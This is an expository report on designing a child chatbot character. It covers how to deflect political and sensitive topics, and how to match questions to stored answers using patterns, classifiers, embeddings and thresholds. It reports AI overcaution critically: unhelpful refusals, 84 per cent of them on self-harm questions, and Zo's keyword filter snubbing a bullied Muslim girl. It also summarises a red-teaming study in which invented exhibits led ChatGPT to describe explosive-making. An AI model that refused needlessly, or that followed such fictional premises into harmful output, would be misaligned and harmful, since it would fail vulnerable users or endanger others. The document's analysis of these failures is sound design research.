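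An in-character line takes more writing, and it can draw attention to what it avoids. According to Fortune (2016), Zo replied to a question about Donald Trump with "People can say some awful things when talking politics so I don't discuss". Xiaoice's reply to a question about toppling the Communist Party was bolder: "Am I stupid? Once I answer you'd take a screengrab." The reply is funny and probably accurate, but it implies that there is an answer worth capturing. Nico's line doesn't suggest a withheld answer, but it implies that the program knows nothing about elections.

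Users may prefer an admission of ignorance to an evasion. Xu and colleagues cite research on replies to abusive messages in which people liked a chatbot better when it apologised and said it still had a lot to learn than when it said it hadn't caught the remark. A chatbot with a child persona could easily say it has a lot to learn about politics, but people may react differently to this reply when they have asked a sincere question.

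None of these experiments tested an open refusal. Refusing openly breaks the character, but the user learns that rephrasing the question won't help, and the program can also suggest where to find an answer.

There is some evidence for the balanced answer. In *Assessing Political Prudence of Open-domain Chatbots*, Bang, Lee and colleagues (2021) call changing the subject "safe but evasive" and object that it rules out politics, one of the most widely discussed topics in society. They built a version of BlenderBot that used Xu and colleagues' classifier to detect politics but replied with relevant text from Wikipedia instead of changing the subject. They sent it and five other chatbots about 1,000 political messages, roughly half neutral and half slanted.

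Another program labelled 15 per cent of the Wikipedia version's replies to neutral messages as strongly partisan, compared with 46 per cent of ordinary BlenderBot's. The method partly explains the gap, because the program was trained on news articles to recognise partisan writing, and Wikipedia's style is neutral by design. People preferred the Wikipedia version for a long conversation in 37 of 60 comparisons with ordinary BlenderBot, a lead small enough to be chance, and in 45 of 60 with a chatbot called PersonaChat. But they usually thought the other chatbot sounded more human.

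None of the six chatbots changed the subject, so the study doesn't show that evasion bores people. The facts the chatbots gave didn't always fit the conversation. For example, the Wikipedia version answered a remark that Alaskans would vote for Trump with the date of the 2016 election. The classifier also missed about 15 per cent of the political messages, and an operator who uses it to trigger deflections can expect similar misses.

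Giving a chatbot a character may not keep it neutral. PersonaChat's designers trained it to talk as if it had a personal profile. Only 5 per cent of its replies to neutral messages were offensive, but 74 per cent were strongly partisan, the most of any chatbot in the study. It answered the remark about Alaska with "i hope you are not being serious".

### Hello Barbie

An operator can also write every line in advance, as Mattel and the software company ToyTalk did for Hello Barbie, a talking doll due in shops in November 2015. *Barbie Wants to Get to Know Your Child* (Vlahos, 2015) followed the doll's development that year. Barbie is an unmarried adult who has had 170 careers, not a child persona, and Sarah Wulfeck, one of the writers, thought of her as "the world's best babysitter". Her audience, though, was children aged about three to nine.

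To speak to the doll, a girl held down its belt buckle, which switched on a microphone in its necklace. The doll sent the recording over Wi-Fi to ToyTalk's servers, where software turned it into text, searched it for keywords and chose one of about 8,000 lines that an actress had recorded, all in less than a second.

The writers planned each conversation as a tree. For a question such as "Hey, how are you?", they listed dozens of words a child might use in reply. "Good", "fine" and similar words led to "Great! Me, too", while "bad" led to "I'm sorry to hear that". They planned for nearly 200 answers to Barbie's question about music. If the software didn't recognise what the child said, Barbie used a fallback such as "Really? No way!", which the writers chose because it suits almost anything.

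Wulfeck expected girls to take the doll to their rooms and ask it things they wouldn't ask an adult, so the team prepared replies for these too. If a girl asked whether Barbie believed in God, the doll might say, "I think a person's beliefs are very personal to them." If a girl said she was being bullied, Barbie would tell her to talk to a grown-up. If a girl asked whether she was pretty, Barbie would tell her yes, but add that she was also smart, talented and funny.

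The reply about God is a deflection, and a child character could use something very similar. The reply about bullying stays on the subject and gives the girl a next step, though it doesn't solve the problem. Nico could say it too, but a nine-year-old who sends other people to a grown-up sounds more like official safety advice than a friend.

Writers scripted everything Barbie said, so Mattel could enforce its standards in meetings. Mattel staff objected to a line that praised a keen reader as "a lover of the literary", because they didn't want Barbie to be the lover of anybody. They also rejected "cockroach", because someone could edit a recording to make the doll swear. Mattel had reason to be careful, since an earlier talking Barbie had said "Math class is tough" in 1992, and after an outcry the company apologised and removed the line.

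The system could also learn which subjects to avoid with a particular child. The writers marked important answers so that Barbie could use them days or weeks later. One of Wulfeck's examples was remembering that a girl's grandmother had died, so that Barbie wouldn't bring it up. A general list of sensitive topics can't do this, because grandmothers are a safe subject for most children.

But approving every line doesn't ensure that each one will suit what the child has just said. In a test that August, Barbie asked a seven-year-old named Tiara what her sister had last done for her. Tiara said that her sister had helped with a project and then destroyed it. Barbie replied with a cheerful fallback that suits almost any answer, "Oh, yeah, tell me more!", and then asked if Tiara had told her sister how cool she was. By then Tiara was gritting her teeth.

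### Waiting for agreement

Gunrock, a University of California, Davis chatbot that competed for the 2018 Alexa Prize, also had a back-story store. It held back its opinion when people were closely divided. Chen, Yu and colleagues explain in *Gunrock* that the program compared a user's statement with more than 71,000 debate topics and 460,000 opinions. If it found a good match and most people agreed, it gave an answer. If opinion was split between 40 and 60 per cent, it said it was still forming its view and asked for the user's.

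This rule saves the designers from deciding what counts as controversial, and the reply would suit a child who hasn't made up his mind. But a view with a 70 per cent majority in a collection of online debates can still offend millions of people. And if the program asks users what they think about a divisive subject, it may have to respond to something much worse than the original question.

Users rated each conversation from 1 to 5, and Chen and colleagues averaged the ratings for each subject, weighted by how much of each conversation it took up. Controversial opinions averaged 3.14, close to the lowest, while animals had the highest average, 3.90. In the final week analysed, controversial opinions had the lowest average, 3.28. These figures cover only 554 exchanges, and people who argue with a smart speaker about divisive subjects may be harder to please anyway.

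Chen and colleagues also found that words such as "religion", "gossip" and "poop" tended to appear in badly rated conversations, so they made Gunrock steer away from them. But users also gave low ratings when they talked about technology, games and animals. The team decided that people were interested in those subjects and improved how Gunrock handled them, and animals became its best subject. Conversations about religion might have been rated badly only because Gunrock was bad at discussing it.

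### When a word is enough

Zo is the closest documented case of a young character who used in-character lines to avoid controversy. Quartz describes her as looking about 14 and writing with a teenage girl's slang and bad punctuation. When asked about Hillary Clinton, she said politics is "something you're not supposed to casually discuss", according to Bloomberg's *Microsoft's New Chatbot Zo Won't Talk Politics or Racism*. There is no sign that Microsoft made her a teenager to avoid controversy.

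Quartz's reporter talked to Zo on and off for more than a year. When she wrote "I get bullied sometimes", Zo responded sympathetically and asked what had happened. When she wrote that she was bullied for being Muslim, Zo answered with lines such as "so i really have no interest in chatting about religion". Zo also deflected a mention of a song played at a bar mitzvah, but not a mention of church on Sunday. If a user kept returning to a blocked subject, Zo left the conversation, in one case saying "like im better than u bye".

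The filter seems to have reacted to words regardless of what the user was saying about them, so a Muslim girl who wanted to talk about bullying got the treatment intended for a troll. Zo's manner made this worse, because a snub from a girl who is supposed to be your friend is an insult, while a neutral message that the program can't discuss religion would only have been unhelpful. A reply can fit the character, as Zo's fit a certain kind of teenager, and still be more hurtful than a plain refusal.

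Microsoft told Quartz that it was still refining Zo's boundaries and used "checks and balances to protect her from exploitation." After the reporter contacted the company, Zo began trying to change the subject when someone mentioned Jews or Arabs, though it still eventually left the conversation.

The filter also failed to prevent offensive replies. Entrepreneur's *Microsoft's 'Zo' Chatbot Picked Up Some Offensive Habits* reports that BuzzFeed News got Zo to call the Qur'an "very violent", despite the ban on discussing religion. Microsoft said it had corrected the errors. An operator could reduce both kinds of failure with a classifier that reads the whole message, but the operator would still have to decide whether a Muslim girl's account of being bullied counts as religion.

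### Users who need help

Xu and colleagues include medical advice and drugs in their list of subjects to avoid because a chatbot might say something dangerous about them. But people who mention an overdose need a reply about the overdose, and suggesting they talk about Cheetos instead could also be dangerous. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their work doesn't deal with how to respond to users who say they want to harm themselves, beyond avoiding sensitive topics.

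Newer models also leave such users without help. Arif, Borah and Mihalcea (2026), in *The Age of Curiosity Meets the Age of AI*, wrote 500 questions of the kind that children aged 7 to 11 ask and sent them to 13 language models. Another model graded the replies. When nothing indicated that the user was a child, 25 per cent of replies were refusals that offered no guidance. Among replies about self-harm, the figure was 84 per cent.

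When an instruction told the models that the user was a child aged 7 to 11, every model's average score rose above 3.8 out of 5, from a range of 2.74 to 3.31 without the instruction. A child persona such as "You are nine" describes only the character, so the model still has to be told, or work out, who the user is.

Sending the user to a trusted adult isn't always safe. Barbie, for example, advises children to talk to a grown-up but doesn't say which one. Arif and colleagues looked at 65 replies to questions in which a parent or another relative might be the one causing harm. About a quarter recommended talking to a parent or family member without any qualification, and fewer than a third clearly suggested someone outside the situation.

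Egal and Taskin (2026) argue in *Safety Systems Watch What the Model Says, Not What the Child Says* that the lists are part of the problem. They examined 174 categories from 17 safety systems, tests and policies. Most of those they could classify described something a model shouldn't produce, and others described what a user was trying to do. Only 15 concerned the user's own situation or the effect on the user. Many of the lists included child abuse as forbidden content, but no category covered a child who reveals that another person is hurting them.

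They give the example of a girl who asks for help with her volcano homework and mentions that her arm hurts because her mother's boyfriend gets angry when she makes mistakes. In a system like Nico's, a classifier trained on Xu and colleagues' list might not flag her message, and the program could answer with a stored line about how much Nico hates homework. If it did flag the message, the program would change the subject. Neither reply would acknowledge what she had said.

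Egal and Taskin tested six public chatbots with five invented messages of this kind in August 2026. None of the 30 replies included an open question about what had happened, which a trained interviewer would ask. All six chatbots recognised the harm when a child reported that a named friend was being abused and asked how to keep it secret. They did much worse when the child mentioned their own injury in passing, which is how children often reveal abuse. The test was small, but the chatbots failed consistently on the most typical cases.

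A new category alone wouldn't fix this. Children often say that a parent yelled at them, so a sensitive detector would raise many false alarms. Existing systems mostly respond to a flag by blocking or refusing, which would silence the child. Telling a parent could alert the abuser, and looking for signs of abuse means inspecting what children say in private.

These studies tested general assistants, but a child character has an extra difficulty, because a nine-year-old isn't a believable source of help. If Nico's operator wants users in danger to get help, the program must detect that a user is in danger before it deflects, then drop the character and speak plainly.

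### How leading assistants handle politics now

The companies behind the leading assistants now treat avoiding politics as a fault. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) lists five forms of bias: refusing a political question without a valid reason, presenting political opinions as the model's own, dismissing the user's view, amplifying it, and covering only one side. By this standard, Zo's refusals were biased, and so is a child character who tells users how he would vote.

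OpenAI tested its models with about 500 questions on 100 subjects, phrased from different political positions. Unjustified refusals were rare. Its GPT-5 models showed about 30 per cent less bias than their predecessors. They did well on neutral questions but showed bias more often on angrily worded ones, which a user who wants to embarrass an operator will probably ask.

Anthropic, which makes the assistant Claude, aims to treat opposing views "with equal depth, engagement, and quality of analysis" (quoted in Fortune, 2025). Its test pairs a left-leaning request with a right-leaning one and compares the replies. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) reports scores of 95 and 96 per cent for two models the company offered that spring. Anthropic also adds neutrality instructions to every conversation on its website.

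A chatbot that refuses both sides equally might look even-handed, and tests can wrongly score it that way. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that GPT-5, used as a grader, sometimes passed a pair of replies as even-handed although one only sounded helpful and neutral and did not engage with the request.

In 2020, a chatbot such as BlenderBot might agree that old people are gross if it didn't change the subject. Operators today can use a model that explains both sides of most arguments reasonably well, so it is harder to defend deflection as the only safe reply.

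Presenting both sides doesn't remove the case for avoiding a subject. A careful summary of two parties' tax plans would sound absurd from Nico, and a simpler version might leave out what matters. People also disagree about what is neutral. Axios' *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias* (2025) points out that President Trump's order against "woke AI" requires chatbots to be free of political bias, but defines bias in a way that favours the government's position on contentious issues. Giving the arguments for and against loving the Communist Party wouldn't have solved Tencent's problem with BabyQ.

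Operators can also still restrict subjects. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, by thezvi, reproduces a list of rules from OpenAI's published guide to how its models should behave. The list includes "No topic is off limits", but only as a guideline, and OpenAI says developers can override most of the guide.

An operator who keeps politics off limits can still treat practical questions differently from requests for opinions. Someone who asks Nico where to vote wants practical information, but a politics classifier may well flag the message. When users ask Claude about voter registration or polling places in the US midterms, Anthropic's website shows a banner that directs them to a nonpartisan voting service. Nico's operator could show a similar banner beside his line about swimming.

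## How a user's words are matched to stored answers

When the sensitive-topic classifier lets a message through, the program has to find the stored answer that fits it. People can ask Nico's age as "How old are you?", "What age are you?" or "are you like 8", and whoever wrote his back-story will have thought of only some of these. The program makes a *wrong match* when it answers a question the user didn't ask, and a *miss* when it sends the fallback even though a suitable answer is stored. A miss makes a child character seem slow, which people half expect, but a wrong match can make an innocent answer sound like a political opinion.

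### Hand-written patterns

In AIML, a language for writing chatbots, an author pairs a pattern with a reply and can use an asterisk to stand for any words. For example, the pattern "I like *" with the reply "What do you like about it?" works when a user says they like tortoises, trains or jazz. But the pattern also matches "I like to think I'm a patient man", which the reply doesn't fit.

A large set of rules can make a good chatbot, at least when users' sentences resemble the text the rules were based on. Sugiyama (2016), in *Building Open-domain Conversational Agent by Statistical Learning with Various Large-scale Corpora*, tested 149,300 AIML rules based on Japanese text chats. When the test sentences came from those chats, judges rated the replies 3.90 out of 5 for naturalness, compared with 3.21 for a method that assembled replies from phrases on Twitter. When the test sentences came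 from Twitter, the rules scored 2.83 and the Twitter method 3.35. Sugiyama attributes the rules' lower score partly to unfamiliar names and partly to word order. The rules matched sentences from the left, so unimportant opening words could trigger the wrong rule. An author writing patterns for a child character would do well to start from real messages to such a character, because adults may talk differently to a child than to each other.

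Bruce Wilcox wrote another language, ChatScript, to overcome the failings of earlier ones. In *Making it Real*, Wilcox and Wilcox (2013) show how an author can tighten a rule that answers declarations of love. A pattern that matches "I", "love" and "you" in that order, with any words in between, also matches "I love steak and I hate you". Limiting each gap to two words excludes that sentence. But the pattern still matches "I do not love you", so the author also has to exclude sentences that contain "not".

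An author can also tell ChatScript to ignore word order, or to accept any word from a set, so that one rule about meat covers hamburgers, steak and lamb. But a broad rule can also match questions meant for another rule. In one of Wilcox and Wilcox's examples, a chatbot answers "I love my parents" to any question that mentions "you" and "parent". When a user asks "Are your parents alive?", this rule responds before the program reaches the rule written for that question. The same mistake would be unsettling from Nico, who lives with his grandmother. To catch such cases, authors put a sample question beside each rule, and ChatScript checks that every sample triggers the right rule.

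Patterns are easy to repair because an author can see which words triggered a bad reply, but they take a lot of work to write. Building Angela, a cat that chats in a phone app, took about 16,000 rules and five months of one person's time.

### Looking up a fact

"What's your name?" and "Who are you?" ask for the same fact, so a chatbot's writer can save work by storing answers under facts instead of questions. Sounding Board stored its answers this way and, after recognising a back-story question, identified which fact the user wanted. Besides factual, back-story and sensitive questions, Fang describes a fourth type, such as "How are you?" or "Why did they do that?" The program had to answer many of these according to the state of the conversation.

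Questions that fit two types cause trouble. "Who's your favourite president?" is phrased like a back-story question but is about politics. A program that tests for back-story questions first will search Nico's repository for his favourite president. If the repository doesn't list one and the program passes the question to a general question-answering service, as Sounding Board did with missing facts, the service might supply a name.

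### Training on examples

Developers can collect examples of each question and train a classifier to recognise new wordings, instead of writing patterns. *Mitigating Harms of LLMs via Knowledge Distillation* (Lewis and White, 2023) describes an animated guide that uses this method at COSI, a science museum in Columbus, Ohio. Speech-recognition software turns the visitor's words into text, and a neural network picks the closest of about 130 stored questions. If a visitor says "Can you help me find the bathroom?", the network should choose "Where is the bathroom?", and the guide speaks the scripted answer.

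Lewis and White list three drawbacks. Visitors can only get answers to the 130 questions, the guide always answers a question in exactly the same words, and the developers have to retrain the classifier whenever the list changes, such as when an exhibit moves. If Nico used the same method, his developers would have to retrain the classifier whenever they gave him a new hobby.

NPCEditor, a program for building characters that answer questions, takes a less obvious approach. It compares the user's question with the stored *answers*. Leuski and Traum (2011), in *NPCEditor*, treat questions and answers as two languages, because words such as "where" are common in questions and rare in answers. The program learns to translate between them from pairs of sample questions and answers:

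1. For each stored pair, it estimates how likely the user's words would be if the user were asking that pair's question. This becomes the pair's weight.
2. It uses the weights to predict how often each word should appear in a good answer. The prediction for a word is the weighted average of its frequency in the stored answers.
3. It compares the prediction with each stored answer, using a measure called Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of word frequencies are identical and grows as they differ. It picks the answer with the lowest divergence, if that answer passes a threshold.

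Suppose someone asks Nico "Got any animals?" and only two stored pairs have any weight, one about pets (0.09) and one about hobbies (0.01). (These numbers are invented.) The pets pair then counts for 90 per cent of the prediction. If "tortoise" is one of the six words in its answer and doesn't appear in the hobbies answer, the word's predicted frequency is 0.9 × 1/6, or 15 per cent. A stored answer that mentions a tortoise will therefore score well, even if its sample questions never used the word "animals".

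Leuski and Traum tested three ways of matching questions to answers on Sergeant Blackwell, a virtual American soldier with 60 sets of answers and 1,261 sample questions. They trained the program on nine-tenths of the questions at a time and tested it on the rest. A conventional classifier put a correct answer first 53 per cent of the time. Matching the user's question to the most similar stored question succeeded 58 per cent of the time, and matching it to the stored answers succeeded 62 per cent of the time. The best method therefore got more than a third of the questions wrong, although every question had a stored answer. Methods have improved since 2011, but a program may still fail to find an answer that somebody has written for it.

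### Comparing meanings

The usual method today is to compare *embeddings*. An embedding is a list of numbers, often several hundred, that represents a sentence. It is produced by a neural network called an encoder, which is trained to give similar embeddings to sentences with similar meanings. For example, "Got any pets?" and "Do you keep animals?" should have similar embeddings even though they share no words.

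A program that uses embeddings to answer questions about Nico works as follows:

1. Before anyone talks to Nico, the encoder turns every stored question into an embedding, and the program saves them.
2. When a message arrives, the encoder turns that into an embedding too.
3. The program calculates how similar the message is to each stored question.
4. It finds the most similar one. If the similarity reaches the *match threshold*, it sends the stored answer. If not, it sends the fallback.

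Programs usually measure similarity by the angle between two embeddings, treating each as an arrow from the origin. The *cosine similarity* of embeddings A and B is

(A · B) ÷ (|A| × |B|)

A · B means multiplying the first number in A by the first in B, the second by the second and so on, then adding up the products. |A| is the length of A, the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. Dividing A · B by |A| × |B| gives 1 when the arrows point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions.

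This invented example uses embeddings with only two numbers each. The user's message is (4, 3), the stored question "Do you have a pet?" is (3, 4) and "Can you swim?" is (−3, 4). All three have a length of 5. The message's similarity to the pet question is (12 + 12) ÷ 25, or 0.96, and its similarity to the swimming question is (−12 + 12) ÷ 25, or 0. The program therefore picks the answer about Biscuit the tortoise.

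To add judo to Nico's back-story, his author can write a new question and answer. The encoder then only has to produce one more embedding, and nothing needs retraining.

Gunrock, which won the 2018 Alexa Prize, answered questions about itself by finding the nearest stored question and giving the answer attached to it. Chen and colleagues used Google's Universal Sentence Encoder to produce the embeddings for this comparison. The store eventually held more than 1,000 answers, with reasons for about 250 of them. When a user asked if it liked the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, Gunrock said it did, especially when the computer Watson competed. When the user asked why, it said it was impressed by what a supercomputer could do.

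Yu, Cohn and colleagues (2019), in *Gunrock: A Social Bot for Complex and Engaging Long Conversations*, collected 34,432 conversations in early 2019 and analysed those in which the user asked at least one question about the bot's back-story. Users who asked more of these questions rated the conversation higher, by an estimated 7 per cent or so for each doubling in the number of questions.

This doesn't show that the back-story caused the higher ratings. People who are enjoying a conversation probably ask more questions, and a longer conversation gives them more time to ask them. In Sounding Board's data, Fang found a weak correlation of 0.15 between conversation length and rating. An early analysis also suggested that extraverted and agreeable users gave higher ratings, and such people may well be more curious about a chatbot's hobbies. Yu and colleagues would have had to switch the back-story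 off for a random half of their users to find out whether it helped.

### Setting the match threshold

Every message has a nearest stored question, even an unrelated message like "What's the boiling point of lead?", so the program needs a minimum similarity score to avoid replying with an irrelevant answer. The similarity scores in the next example are invented.

Nico's store contains the question "Do you like your teacher?" with the answer "Yes, she's really nice." A user asks, "Do you like your president?" The two questions differ by one word and have a similarity of 0.78. If the threshold for a match is 0.70, Nico gives the stored answer and so endorses the president.

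Raising the threshold to 0.85 prevents this. But then a user who asks "What age are you?" gets "Huh? I don't get it", because that question scores only 0.82 against "How old are you?", although the two questions mean the same thing.

A threshold of 0.80 would handle both messages correctly, but it would fail if another user asked "Do you like our president?" and that question scored 0.83. No single threshold can separate all harmless rewordings from dangerous near-misses, because their scores overlap. The score measures how alike two questions are overall, so it can be high even when a single word changes the meaning.

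This is why the sensitive-topic check has to come before the lookup. If the program only checked messages that had failed to match, it would never check the question about the president. Checking the reply instead wouldn't help, because "Yes, she's really nice" is political only as an answer to that question.

Some political questions will still get through. The classifier that Xu and colleagues built for BlenderBot missed about one political message in nine. Nico's author can prepare for these by putting political questions in the store, with deflections as their answers. The stored question "Do you like the president?" would then be the closest match, and Nico would say he has swimming tomorrow. The author can also write answers that name their subject, such as "Miss Bell's really nice, she lets us feed the fish." That answer would confuse a user who had asked about the president, but it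 wouldn't read as an endorsement. A plain yes or no is much riskier, because it agrees or disagrees with whatever the user asked.

### What each mistake costs

An operator can try several thresholds on a sample of real messages, count the mistakes and decide how bad each kind is. Suppose that a trial produces these results, which are also invented:

| Threshold | Wrong matches | Misses | Total if a wrong match costs ten misses | Total if a wrong match costs two misses |
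|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 40 | 60 | 460 | 140 |
| 0.85 | 8 | 220 | 300 | 236 |

If one wrong match is as bad as ten misses, the weighted total is 40 × 10 + 60, or 460, at the 0.70 threshold and 8 × 10 + 220, or 300, at 0.85, so 0.85 is better. If a wrong match is only as bad as two misses, the totals are 140 and 236, and 0.70 is better. The higher threshold prevents 32 wrong matches but adds 160 misses, so it is better only if a wrong match is worse than five misses.

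The right match threshold depends on the rest of the system. A good sensitive-topic check removes most of the wrong matches that could embarrass anyone. The remaining wrong matches are mostly non sequiturs, so the operator can set a lower threshold. The Loebner judges who talked to Joe the janitor disliked "I don't know" even more than a non sequitur, and would presumably have wanted the threshold lower still. If a language model can write a decent reply when nothing matches, a missed match does little harm and the threshold can be higher.

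NPCEditor chooses its threshold automatically by testing the classifier on a random part of the training data. A designer can change what this process optimises, which would probably be worthwhile for a character like Nico, because a standard measure of accuracy treats an endorsement of the president as no worse than a wrong answer about lettuce.

### When nothing matches

A character will use its fallbacks often, so they need some variety. About 18 per cent of Angela's rules were "quibbles", Wilcox and Wilcox's term for vague replies that depend on the form of the message. For example, a question that begins "Does he" could get the reply "You'd have to ask him that." When Wilcox and Wilcox tried skipping the quibble after a statement and moving straight to the next subject, testers disliked it because they wanted some sign that Angela had heard them.

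NPCEditor's characters have a set of lines for questions they can't answer, such as "I do not know anything about it". If a character uses several of these in a row, it suggests a topic to ask about. Nico could ask if the user wants to hear what Biscuit did on Saturday. This would help keep users on subjects that the stored answers cover, and it also suits a nine-year-old.

Wilcox and Wilcox sometimes had their chatbots pick "yes", "no" or "maybe" at random when they didn't understand a yes-or-no question. They found this could make Angela accept unusual requests by accident, which they regarded as part of the fun. Random answers would be reckless in a child character, who might agree to something sexual or support a war.

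### Negation, follow-ups and mishearing

A sentence and its opposite often have similar embeddings, because they are about the same thing and share most of their words. "What food do you hate?" might match "What food do you love?", and Nico would answer "Fish fingers!" A ChatScript author can write a rule that rejects particular words, which isn't possible with a similarity score alone. An author using embeddings can instead store both questions, so that the right one is likely to be the closer match, or have a second model compare the message more carefully with the best few candidates. Answering in full sentences helps here too, since "I love fish fingers" is true whichever question the user asked.

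Follow-up questions are harder to match, because "Why?" can't be understood without the line before it. Gunrock solves this for answers that have author-written reasons. Angela had more than 1,500 replies to "why", each usable only straight after a particular line. Wilcox and Wilcox think replies of this kind, which respond to what the user has just said, were the main reason Angela seemed so much better than their earlier chatbots. People also turn questions round by adding "and you?", so the pair listed about 585 questions that Angela might ask and checked that she could answer them herself.

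A follow-up can also be about a sensitive subject without naming it. Suppose Nico deflects a question about one candidate and the user then types "What about the other one?" The message contains no political words, so the classifier also needs the previous exchange as input.

Some users repeat a question when the chatbot avoids it. In the 2010 Loebner contest, a judge asked Wilcox and Wilcox's chatbot Suzette who she was voting for. She tried to avoid the question, and he kept repeating it, sometimes in different words. Suzette had rules for detecting repetition, so her replies asked him to stop, then grew angrier, then despairing and finally bored. The judge decided that she was human. "You already asked me that!" would still be better for Nico than five identical remarks about swimming, even though Nico's operator isn't trying to fool anyone.

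In a voice system, mistakes can happen before the matching starts. If the software transcribes "Do you like your present?" as "Do you like your president?", Nico will refuse to answer a harmless question about his birthday present. If it makes the opposite mistake, the classifier won't detect the political question.

Gunrock used the speech recogniser's estimate, from 0 to 1, of how likely it was to be right. If the scores for the whole message and for every word were below 0.1, the program asked the user to repeat it. If the overall score was below 0.4, it looked for a phrase that sounded similar and fitted the conversation. It could then correct "secure holiday" to "obscure holidays", a subject it had just suggested, and "high ally" to the sport "jai alai".

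Leuski and Traum found that speech recognition errors did little harm. They had 20 people ask Sergeant Blackwell 20 questions each, and compared his answers to the software's transcripts with his answers to accurate ones. The *word error rate*, which is the number of wrong, missing and extra words divided by the number of words the person said, averaged 37 per cent. Three judges rated the answers, and their ratings for the two sets didn't differ significantly until the error rate reached 60 per cent.

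That figure is probably too optimistic. At each error rate, Leuski and Traum averaged the ratings for all questions with that rate or a lower one, so good ratings for clear recordings could have hidden a decline among poor ones. The average is also a poor guide to how the system handles controversial topics, because mishearing a single word, such as "present" as "president", can make a harmless question political.

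The museum guide's microphone also picked up visitors talking to each other and a researcher giving them instructions, and the software treated all of this as questions for the guide. A child character in a shop or classroom would have the same problem.

### Several languages

An author who relies on patterns has to rewrite them for every language, because word order and word endings differ. Embeddings make this easier because a multilingual encoder gives a sentence and its translation similar embeddings, so the chatbot can match "¿Cuántos años tienes?" to "How old are you?" in an English store. But a threshold that works in English may be too strict or too loose in Spanish, so the operator has to test it separately. The sensitive-topic classifier also needs testing in each language, or political questions in Spanish may go straight to the lookup.

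The answers also need more than a literal translation. Most languages have some equivalent of Shibuya Mirai's childlike hiragana, such as the slang of a particular age group or the choice of word for "you", and a careless translation could easily make Nico sound too old.

### Questions nobody wrote an answer for

Even a perfect matching method can't find an answer that isn't in the store. *Large-scale Collection and Analysis of Personal Questions for Dialogue Agents* (Sugiyama, Meguro and Higashinaka, 2016) measures how much a large store covers by comparing one with real conversations. To build the store, the researchers asked 42 people to write at least 100 questions for each of six characters. These were a man and a woman in their twenties, a man and a woman in their fifties, and two robots, only one of which had a body. This produced 26,595 questions, which an assistant sorted into 10,082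 groups of questions with the same meaning. The most common questions were about the character's name, birthplace and home, whether they could drive and whether they had a pet.

The researchers then checked the store against 490 personal questions from text chats between people, and it covered only 41 per cent of them. Most of the others named something specific, such as a particular hot-spring resort. Sugiyama estimates that more flexible matching could raise coverage to about 50 per cent, for instance by treating a question about instruments "besides the clarinet" as a question about instruments in general. Answering no to everything else would keep the character fairly consistent, but Sugiyama expects it would irritate users.

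Adding more questions has limited value. The questions written by about 20 people gave the store most of the coverage it would ever have, and further contributors mainly added questions that nobody else had thought of. Nearly two-thirds of the groups contained only one question.

When the assistant sorted the groups into broader topics, opinions on politics came third with 78 groups, behind favourite foods with 137 and character with 121. These figures count the different questions people thought of, not how often they would ask them. But an author who leaves politics out of the store leaves out many questions that people can easily come up with, and each of them could be matched by mistake to the answer for a different question.

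None of the six characters was a child, and the questions depended on who the character was. People asked the robots whether they could run or had emotions. The ranking of the most frequent questions for robots correlated slightly negatively with the rankings for humans. Even among the humans, the rankings for the woman in her twenties and the man in his fifties had a correlation of only 0.25. So Nico's author can't simply reuse a list of questions written for an adult. Collecting questions for a nine-year-old in the same way would also be an easy test of whether adults raise politics less often with a child.

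### Stored facts in a language model's prompt

Operators can now use stored answers without sending them word for word. In *retrieval-augmented generation*, the program searches for the facts most relevant to the user's message and puts them in a language model's prompt with the recent conversation. The model then writes the reply. If a user asks whether Biscuit would enjoy Nico's school, the program can retrieve the lines about the tortoise and about Miss Bell, and the model can combine them into an answer that nobody wrote in advance. A slightly wrong match also matters less, because the model can ignore a fact that doesn't help.

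A chatbot with a small store of text may not need to search it. Angela's biography, from which Wilcox and Wilcox wrote her script, was 25 pages long. Many current language models could take all of it in a single prompt, although a longer prompt takes more computation to process. Retrieval becomes more useful as the back-story grows, or when the character also has to know about a larger subject, such as the services of a city ward.

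Lewis and White planned a system of this kind for the museum, keeping the old questions and answers as source material along with pages from the museum's website. To test whether models would stick to the material, they supplied the relevant passages and studied 100 replies, chosen because the models differed most on them. ChatGPT, with detailed instructions, gave false information in 34 and said something true that the passages didn't support in another 43. A much smaller model, trained on corrected examples, made each of these mistakes 6 times. The sample was chosen to include difficult cases and the ChatGPT model dates from 2023, so these numbers don't show how often a current model would fail.

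The distinction is still useful for a child character. A museum guide does little harm by adding a true fact from outside the script. But if Nico correctly explains how parliament works, he has broken character and started discussing politics, and a check for false statements wouldn't detect it.

Users can also get a model to produce harmful content by inventing part of the story. Lewis and White asked about exhibits that didn't exist and, in 18 of 20 attempts, got ChatGPT to produce harmful content within a few turns. When asked about a fictitious military exhibit, it described how explosive devices are made. The smaller model produced harmful content only twice, but it often repeated the user's offensive remarks. Someone could try this on Nico by inventing a rally his grandmother took him to and asking what he shouted there. A stored answer can't include details about the invented rally,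 but a language model might make them up unless its instructions tell it to reject events that aren't in the back-story.

Operators can therefore combine the two methods, sending fixed answers to questions about important facts, such as Nico's age, and letting the model answer the rest. Even then, the model may state a fact correctly and then contradict it later in the conversation.

More recently, *guardrail* toolkits, which control what goes into and comes out of a language model, have also used matching against stored examples. With Nvidia's NeMo Guardrails, an operator can write sample messages, such as "Who should I vote for?" and "Is the president any good?", and specify how the chatbot should respond to messages like them. The toolkit uses embeddings to find the samples closest to the user's message. It can then act on the closest one directly, or show the samples to a language model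 and have it classify the message. The second option is slower, but a language model is more likely to distinguish "Is the teacher any good?" from "Is the president any good?"

An operator who acts directly on the closest sample has to set a threshold again, but this time a missed match is worse than a wrong one. If a question about his teacher is mistaken for politics, Nico talks about swimming, but if a political question is missed, he may tell the user how to vote. The threshold for recognising politics should therefore be much lower than the one for answering questions about Biscuit.

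## Keeping the character consistent

Even when the program finds the right stored answer, its next reply may contradict that answer. A user who hears that Nico is an only child and then hears about his sister may stop playing along or start looking for other mistakes.

### Four kinds of consistency

Stored facts have to agree with each other. One writer might have Nico say "I'm an only child" in answers about family, while another has him complain in answers about food that his sister steals his chips. Each line is harmless on its own, and the two may be hundreds of entries apart. Better matching can't fix the contradiction, because the program already sends each line when it should.

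Generated text has to agree with the stored answers. In Nico's stored answers, Biscuit bites fingers. If a user asks whether Biscuit has ever hurt anyone, a language model may well reply that he's the gentlest tortoise in the world, because people often say that about their pets.

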